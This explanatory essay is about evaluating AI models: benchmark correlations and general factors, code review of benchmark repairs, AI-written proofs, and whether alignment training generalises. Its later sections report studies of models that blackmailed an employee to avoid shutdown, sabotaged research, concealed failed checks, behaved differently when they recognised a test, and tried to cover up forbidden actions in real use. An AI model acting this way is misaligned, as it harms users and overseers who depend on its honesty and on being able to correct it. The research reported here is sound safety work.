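Other tools look for the intermediate results of a calculation, such as the 62 in (27 + 35) × 2. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a method that finds these results more reliably than earlier methods, though they present this as a preliminary result. If the method works well, it could help show whether a model solved a benchmark problem in steps or recalled the answer.

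In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the company Goodfire, Cammarata is more optimistic about full understanding. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which would make single neurons hard to interpret. Cammarata argues that these researchers misread the best-known evidence, and that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. In one older image network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

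Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, understanding the neurons is not enough. Nikankin and colleagues could label 91% of the neurons important for arithmetic, but still needed interventions to show how these worked together on a single subtraction.

Fine-tuning probes, linear probes and interventions also require control over a model's training or activations, which outsiders have for open-weight models but usually not for the leading commercial ones. A buyer can ask the developer for such evidence. If the developer says a probe found the relevant quantity inside the model, the buyer should also ask how changing that quantity affected the model's answers.

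## Reading many benchmarks together, and unsolved problems as a test

Outsiders usually can't retrain a model or look inside it, but they can compare its published scores on many tests. A leak or shortcut that works on one test shouldn't help on another, so a model that scored well because of it should do worse on other tests. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields.

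People show a similar pattern. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that those who did well on one kind of mental test usually did well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, g, explained this pattern.

### How to extract a general factor

Here are invented scores for four models on three tests:

| Model | Maths | Code | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
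| B | 50 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The most common method, principal component analysis, has four steps:

1. Put the tests on the same scale. Each test has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 22.4, so scores of 30, 50, 70 and 90 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.
2. Correlate each pair of tests by multiplying the two rescaled scores of every model and averaging the products. All three correlations are 0.4.
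3. Find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between models, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This is the first principal component. Because the correlations are equal, each test gets the same weight, 0.58.
4. Divide the component's variance, 1.8, by the total variance, which is 1 per test or 3 in all. The component explains 60%.

A single number per model therefore accounts for 60% of the variation. Converted back into test scores, that number predicts that D scores 90 and the others score 50 on every test. These predictions are exactly right for D, but for A they are 20 points too high in maths and 20 points too low in law.

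The component here explains only the difference between D and the other three, A, B and C. Without D, each correlation changes from 0.4 to −0.5, and the average explains nothing because it is the same for A, B and C. Hernández-Orallo (2019) makes the general point in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that such correlations depend on both the tests and the group that takes them.

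Factor analysis, a related method, separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each. It describes the rescaled score z of model i on test j by

zᵢⱼ = wⱼ × Gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

G is the model's value on the general factor, w is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and e is the remainder. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses this method on language models and describes the analogy with human tests as mathematical rather than cognitive. A good fit shows that the scores have this form, not that G is something inside the model.

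### How much one factor explains

Three recent analyses give quite different shares. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used models from 2023 to 2025 and well-known tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a public leaderboard from July 2026 and counted each effort setting of a model as a separate entry. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used only benchmarks created since 2023. Krakauer also cites a study by Ilić and Gignac that used far more models.

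| Analysis | Data | Variance explained by the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model settings, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | about 50% |
| Human test-takers, according to Krakauer | Many test batteries | 40–60% |

The table doesn't show that language models have more general intelligence than people. A group with a wider range of ability produces a larger first component, as D did, and Krakauer's models range from Llama 2 70B to the much stronger o1-preview. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from similar models.

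The number of factors also depends partly on the method. Zhu found one factor using the usual statistical rule, which keeps a component only if it is larger than random data of the same shape would produce. Zhu reports that other researchers found three factors, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight.

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the idea to practical use. It combines scores from 39 benchmarks into one scale, so that people can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each benchmark, which we can write as

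expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's value on the index, D is the value at which a model would score 50%, and a sets how steep the curve is. With invented values of D = 150 and a = 0.1, a model at 140 should score 27% and one at 160 should score 73%. A plain average treats all benchmarks as interchangeable. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, criticises this because a right answer to a harder question should count for more.

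Epoch AI then looked at the second component, which captures variation the first left unexplained. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5. The component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, so it could be partly chance, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding and agents at the time.

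A small second component can still be useful. Zhu predicted each model's scores on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from its scores on the other tests. The average of the other tests explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This is some reason to publish the scores separately, although the advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods.

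### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. The first component could be equally large in both worlds.

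The statistician Godfrey Thomson raised a similar objection to Spearman in 1916. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each test requires a random 50 of them. Two tests then share about 25 skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. With 12 such tests, the first component would explain about 54% of the variance even though no general ability exists.

A model's size and age also account for some of the correlation between benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is often a proxy for the number of parameters. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. For newer models, whose sizes are mostly secret, Zhu used the release date instead, which explained about half of the variation in the main factor. After a similar correction,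 the share of variation explained by Krakauer's first component fell from 90% to 77%.

These corrections show that a general factor found across several years of models largely measures how new a model is. For a buyer choosing between two models from the same month, correlations among models of about the same age are more relevant. The corrections don't refute the idea of a shared ability, however. A larger or newer model may really be better at everything, and Zhu notes that removing the effect of the date also removes real progress.

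Shared training data and practice for the same tests could also raise scores on different benchmarks together. If every developer practises for the same 12 popular benchmarks and gets better at it each year, the newest models will lead on all 12. In the Train-before-Test experiment, however, rankings on different benchmarks agreed better after all the models had received equal practice. Uneven practice had evidently been reducing the agreement, which is evidence against practice as the main explanation. The experiment doesn't separate a shared ability from the effect of similar training text.

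Epoch AI suggests testing the contingent view by finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is hard because nobody outside the developers knows what would be unusual for a given model.

### One model's abilities

A factor describes differences between models, so it is weak evidence of how abilities are connected within any one of them. In the example, A, B and C have the same value on the component but opposite strengths. If every model in a sample were equally good, there would be no general factor, however the abilities inside each model were connected. To learn whether two abilities depend on each other in one model, researchers have to change one and measure the effect on the other. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues did this when they trained a model to move one block and found that it could not move another.

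After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and inferred that improving one ability comes at the expense of another. But subtracting a component with nearly equal weights leaves each model with remainders that add up to about zero, so if one is high, others must be low. With five tests, this arithmetic alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive, such as advanced mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59), are more informative, though with only 19 models they are weak evidence too.

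*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring a model's breadth directly, by plotting its success rate against task difficulty, without assuming any hidden intelligence behind it. Suppose two models average 80%, but one fails only the hardest fifth of the tasks while the other fails a random fifth, including some very easy ones. The first is more predictable, and therefore more general in the paper's sense. This approach avoids the dispute over g, but somebody still has to choose the population of tasks and decide what counts as difficult.

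Tasks that are easy for people can be difficult for models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed a general factor in the scores of 156 models, then gave ten models tests adapted from neuropsychology. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it saw the boxes as a picture and 0.989 when it also got a text description, although the text added no information. Eleven people did about equally well in both versions. A high score on the general factor did not reveal this weakness, because none of the ordinary benchmarks required the skill in that form.

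### Do models do better on tests than in use?

If developers train their models for all the popular benchmarks, even consistently high scores could overstate what a model can do. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded SSI, argued in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025 that something like this was happening. He found it hard to reconcile models' results on difficult tests with their small economic effect, and with mistakes such as introducing a second bug while fixing the first, then bringing back the first while fixing the second.

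Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. Developers choose what models practise in reinforcement learning, and he suspects they take ideas from the tests they want the models to do well on. He also said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

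There is good evidence that practice raises scores, such as the experiments in which newer models lost their lead once older ones had practised equally. The claim about generalisation rests more on the analogy and the amount of data. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the text a model has, yet doesn't make some of the model's mistakes. Patel objected that a model's main training may amount to 10,000 hours of practice in every subject at once. A student who had done that would be far more useful than one who had only entered programming contests, even if both learned slowly.

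Code reviews allow a more direct comparison of test scores with the standards of real projects. SWE-bench Verified accepts a repair if it passes automated tests, but in a real project a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, must also approve it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

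The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR, which evaluates AI models, therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counted as 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower than on the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed those tests.

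Some of the rejected repairs did not solve the problem or broke other code, and these support the worry about test scores most directly. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions, which the models might have avoided with better instructions. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. For these reasons, METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

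METR assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that failed the tests, but OpenAI found that some of the tests are too strict. When METR had maintainers review some of the failed repairs, they found a wrongly rejected repair in only 1 of 27 tasks, so overly strict tests probably explain little of the gap in these projects.

The study is stronger evidence that the benchmark leaves out part of the job than that models generalise poorly. Other benchmarks can include more of the job, as FrontierCode does by testing whether repairs are good enough to accept. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 maintainers defined what their projects would accept, with about 40 hours of work per task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a repair that fails any essential requirement scores zero, even if it passes the automated tests.

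### From FrontierMath to unsolved problems

Results in mathematics were very different in 2026. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, originally had 300 questions. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes them as ranging from advanced undergraduate level to problems that challenge even Fields Medal winners. The best of the first models tested solved less than 2% of them. Scientific American took this to mean that those models could not reason.

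Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best score for 2025 as 40.7%, very close to the median forecast of 40%. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026.

FrontierMath's answers are whole numbers or other short expressions that a program can check. The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written when scores were much lower, argues that finding such answers takes different skills from writing proofs, which is most of what mathematicians do. By that argument, a model could become very good at FrontierMath through practice and still be of little use in research. In an *Epoch After Hours* podcast interview published by March 2026, a guest who regularly asked models for ideas about deep open problems called those ideas "almost always sort of nonsense".

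On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods were known, but the hypothesis was that every method must take at least cⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed c greater than 1.

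A method refutes it if, for every such c, the number of steps eventually grows more slowly than cⁿ. For example, if c were 1.3, a puzzle with n = 400 variables would take about 4 × 10⁴⁵ steps, while a hypothetical method that took 2^√n steps would need about a million.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's result came with a proof that the program Lean had checked, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal version of Claude had found the paper's central algorithm on 16 October without human input.

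### What a new proof rules out

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. With an ordinary benchmark, a tester has to search for leaks, write new questions or trust the developer, and none of these methods is certain. In this case the training data would, if anything, have misled the model, because many published results assumed that the hypothesis was true. The model also couldn't have relied on a cue in the question or a fault in the scoring, since Lean checks every step of a proof. Memorisation and shortcuts of this kind are the two explanations that are hardest to rule out with the other tests.

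A new result can still be built from old ideas. On the same day, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted it in November, but said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that it lacked proper credit for the earlier human work it depends on. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too, so this doesn't make the proof less of an achievement. But it does make it hard to judge how far the result is from the training data, and that distance may be much smaller than the problem's fame suggests.

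The proofs are strong evidence against reading Sutskever's comparison to mean that drilled models can do little beyond the problems they have practised. They don't show whether models learn less from each example than people do, because a student who needed 10,000 hours of practice where another needed 100 might still prove important theorems later.

### Missing failures and checkable answers

A model's famous successes don't show how often it succeeds. Five proofs might come from ten attempted problems or ten thousand, and companies have little reason to publish the failures. They can also let many copies of a model work on one problem and keep the attempt that passes the proof checker. The result shows what the model can do at its best, which matters for forecasting what AI may discover, but it doesn't show how often the model will be right when someone asks it once.

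Publishing a fixed list of problems before the models try them would solve part of this. Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* discusses one such list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved research problems. Its results can include the failures, but any success rate would apply only to problems like those on the list.

Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. So the evidence that these models are useful in mathematics isn't limited to a few famous, selected proofs. But preprints only cover research that produced something, so these figures leave out cases where a model wasted a mathematician's time.

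The successes also come from fields where a program can check the answer. That makes the evidence unusually reliable but also makes training easier, because a developer can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward the proofs that pass. No program can decide in the same way whether a legal argument is persuasive or a repair will be easy for the next programmer to understand. A model could therefore generalise very well in mathematics and still fail the maintainers' review.

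## Judging whether good behaviour on a narrow test carries over

Some tests measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do, for example whether it lies, flatters people or helps with a crime. They assess its alignment, which is how closely its behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Developers often train a model until it behaves well on such tests. As with a high score in maths or coding, it is then unclear whether the model has learned the value the developers had in mind or only how to act in cases like those on the test.

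### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

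After training, the agent reliably got the coin when it was at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write the condition as

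training levels: π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)

changed levels: π ≈ π(R′), but not π(R)

Here π is the agent's behaviour, π(R) is the best behaviour for the intended goal of getting the coin, and π(R′) is the best behaviour for the substitute goal of reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels the two goals lead to the same behaviour, so no test on such levels can show which one the agent has learned.

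Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The difference is too large to be chance, since its margin of error is about ±0.6 points, but the trained agent may have just been better at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. A score for good behaviour should therefore be compared with a baseline, the score of a system that lacks the value being tested.

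The agent might have learned to head for the end wall, not just to move right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so this part and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

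Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a similar game, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. The researchers had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location. So the amount of training variety that fixes the problem in one task may not be enough in another.

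Armstrong and colleagues also tested their own method, which uses unrewarded pictures from the new levels to produce two possible goals. After a person chose the right goal and the agent practised on the new levels, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of them. The method is proprietary, and some of the gain may come from the extra practice.

### A wrong goal or a lost skill?

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond game-playing agents. Under their definition, the model's behaviour in the new setting must fit some goal other than the intended one, but the model must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well. The definition doesn't require the model to want anything or to represent a goal internally.

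In one experiment, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles but followed the guide and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. An agent that did nothing would have scored about zero, so a wrong goal can do more harm than a lost skill.

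A language model showed a milder version of this failure. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of expressions with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6. In each example, the computer asked for the unknown values and then gave the answer. Gopher also handled one or three unknowns correctly. But when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was before answering 8. A test that scored only the final answers would have missed the needless question.

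A test can also be too short to reveal a wrong goal. In another game, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps. An agent trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields at the expense of apples in longer games, even after all the monsters had gone, while an agent trained on 100-step games did not. Anyone who tests an assistant in short chats and then uses it for day-long jobs runs a similar risk.

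### Training Claude on the test's dilemmas and on other material

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one, models handling a company's email learned that an employee who was about to shut them down was having an affair, and some of them blackmailed him.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The paper measured how often the model misbehaved in three sets of dilemmas, which offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

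| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model does nothing wrong | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation had little effect by themselves. To get the reasoned responses, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as telling the model to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, then deleted them before training.

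In the advice data, the model answers a user's question rather than facing a dilemma or taking action itself. For instance, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to act with less human approval. Claude drafted an answer to each question, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%, so the content of the answers mattered much more than the topic.

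Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that looked for many other kinds of misconduct. Training on similar dilemmas had almost eliminated misbehaviour on the original test, but it didn't improve the audit results. The model trained on advice had the best overall result. They warn that training on similar dilemmas makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

Anthropic's released models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like the test's, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

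Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failure to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools to act with. They think that when a dramatic scenario gave it tools, it fell back on what it had learned from its main training text, which includes many stories about dangerous machines. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

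Before the usual chat training, they therefore trained models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 19% can't be compared directly with the 22% above, because it covers only blackmail and comes from a differently trained model. None of the stories was aimed at the test, and many described events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

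A model could learn to recite such documents without acting on them. Models that recalled the constitution better also did better on the blackmail test, which suggests they had learned more than the wording. But they answered differently when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

The experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and smaller models, which are now old, and Anthropic has no systematic evidence of how the methods work on larger models. The dilemmas were fictional. The test also wasn't fully independent of the training. To generate the advice data, the researchers started with a summary of the behaviour that worried them, and they tried many datasets while watching the test results. The test therefore influenced their choice of training data, even when the data didn't come from it. This makes the audit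 better evidence, but it also covers a limited list of failures.

Training against a test can also produce improvements that carry over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and falling for tricks that bypass a model's safeguards. The agents tried to improve scores on several public benchmarks at once. Their best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark withheld from the agents, in long audit conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

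The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues mostly asked whether a method that reduces deception on some tests also reduces it on others. Kutasov and colleagues asked whether a method that reduces blackmail and sabotage also reduces misconduct in general, which requires broader generalisation. Using several benchmarks may also have kept the methods from fitting the quirks of any one.

Examples of good behaviour alone do not always determine which values a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the documents. A test with cases like the examples might not distinguish these models.

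### Narrow training that changes behaviour widely

The opposite failure occurs when training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour far outside it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The models had apparently learned from what seemed to be the intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

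In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for causes in the training process, the original model and the data. They varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without becoming misaligned more broadly, but found no good example. This is some evidence that the broader misalignment isn't just bad luck in a single training run, though they tried this with only one narrow task.

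The damage is broad but uneven, so a model may still answer some questions well. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after the narrow training. They used its activations from before that training, taken when it had read the question but not yet answered. They also found that the training shifted the activations in similar directions for the training prompts and for the unrelated questions. This fits the idea that the training changes something that many kinds of answer share, but it doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not report reversing the shifts to see whether the answers improved.

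A test of the trained task can't reveal such damage. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a company's code and then tests only its coding would see a normal score. A short general test may also miss the damage. If 5% of question types are affected, a test of 20 types chosen at random has a 36% chance of including none of them.

### Do capabilities generalise further than alignment?

Some researchers expect a model's skills to carry over to new conditions more reliably than its values. One argument is that planning, reasoning and noticing mistakes help with almost any task, so even badly designed training teaches them, but good values raise the score only where people have designed the feedback correctly. For example, if the people who rate a model's answers prefer flattery, training will favour flattery over honesty but still improve the model's command of language.

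Another argument is that an agent can detect some faults after training but not others. If it forgets to carry digits when adding up a company's accounts, its totals won't match the bank's, and it can look for the mistake. But if it has learned to please its manager instead of telling the truth, it will find no such mismatch, because its behaviour meets the standard it has learned.

Others think that values could carry over just as well. A model that predicts human writing has to learn what people approve of and condemn, so alignment training may only have to connect this knowledge to the model's behaviour. People can often apply their values to a new situation as soon as they understand it, well before they are good at dealing with it. The small advice dataset supports this view. So does emergent misalignment, because if a little bad training can change behaviour across many subjects, a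 little good training might too.

However, the block-tower probes suggested that a model may not use all the knowledge it contains, so it may represent what people value without acting on those values.

Goal misgeneralisation, by definition, includes only cases in which the skill carried over but the goal did not. Examples such as CoinRun therefore can't show whether skills or goals fail more often, although CoinRun is often taken as evidence that skills carry over further. The X-ray and wildlife models that failed in new places show that skills are often lost too. Nobody has a common scale for comparing the two kinds of failure.

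The argument about correction still seems sound. Many mistakes in reasoning come to light without anyone's help, but somebody has to notice and correct a mistaken value. That doesn't mean alignment training must stay narrow, and Kutasov and colleagues showed that the choice of material makes a large difference. Recent experience at Anthropic is mixed. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, had judged most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

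### Holding back a family of tests

The practical answer is to keep some behavioural tests out of training altogether. A single held-back set of similar dilemmas isn't enough, since a model that has learned only how to act in such dilemmas would pass it. The tests should form a family that targets the same value in different ways:

1. Write down the value and the range of situations the claim covers.
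2. Build tests that differ from the training cases in setting (an office, a hospital, a software project), in stakes (a small lie as well as a major crime) and in format (a short chat, a long job with tools, a request for advice).
3. Give the tests to people who do not design the training.
4. Run them before and after training, with a baseline for a model that lacks the value.
5. Replace any test once its results have influenced the choice of training data or method.

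The last step guards against the overfitting that comes from reusing a test.

In this invented example, a developer trained a model on blackmail dilemmas and claims that the model is now honest with the people who supervise it. Each test has 400 separate scenarios.

| Test | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|
| New dilemmas like those in training | 22% | 1% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI with another name | 30% | 9% |
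| Low stakes: the model can hide a late report | 20% | 14% |
| Long coding job: the model can conceal a failed check | 18% | 17% |

The margin of error is about ±5 points for each of the last two changes, so the 6-point fall in the low-stakes test is probably real but could be very small, and the 1-point fall in the coding test could easily be chance. The results support the claim that the model now avoids blackmail in such dilemmas. They don't support the claim about honesty, and the coding test gives a buyer who wants a programming assistant a reason to reject it.

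A model with a perfect test result may still fail occasionally. If it misbehaves in none of n independent scenarios, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of misbehaviour is about 3/n. For 400 scenarios, that is 0.75%, or 7,500 cases in a million similar situations. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, in which case its good behaviour may not carry over to real use.

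Records of real use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that Anthropic's interpretability team now helps to investigate the causes. When an investigation finds a new kind of failure, developers should set aside some variations of the incident, with other settings, stakes and formats, before training on the incident and close copies of it. They can later use those variations to check whether the training did more than remove that one symptom.
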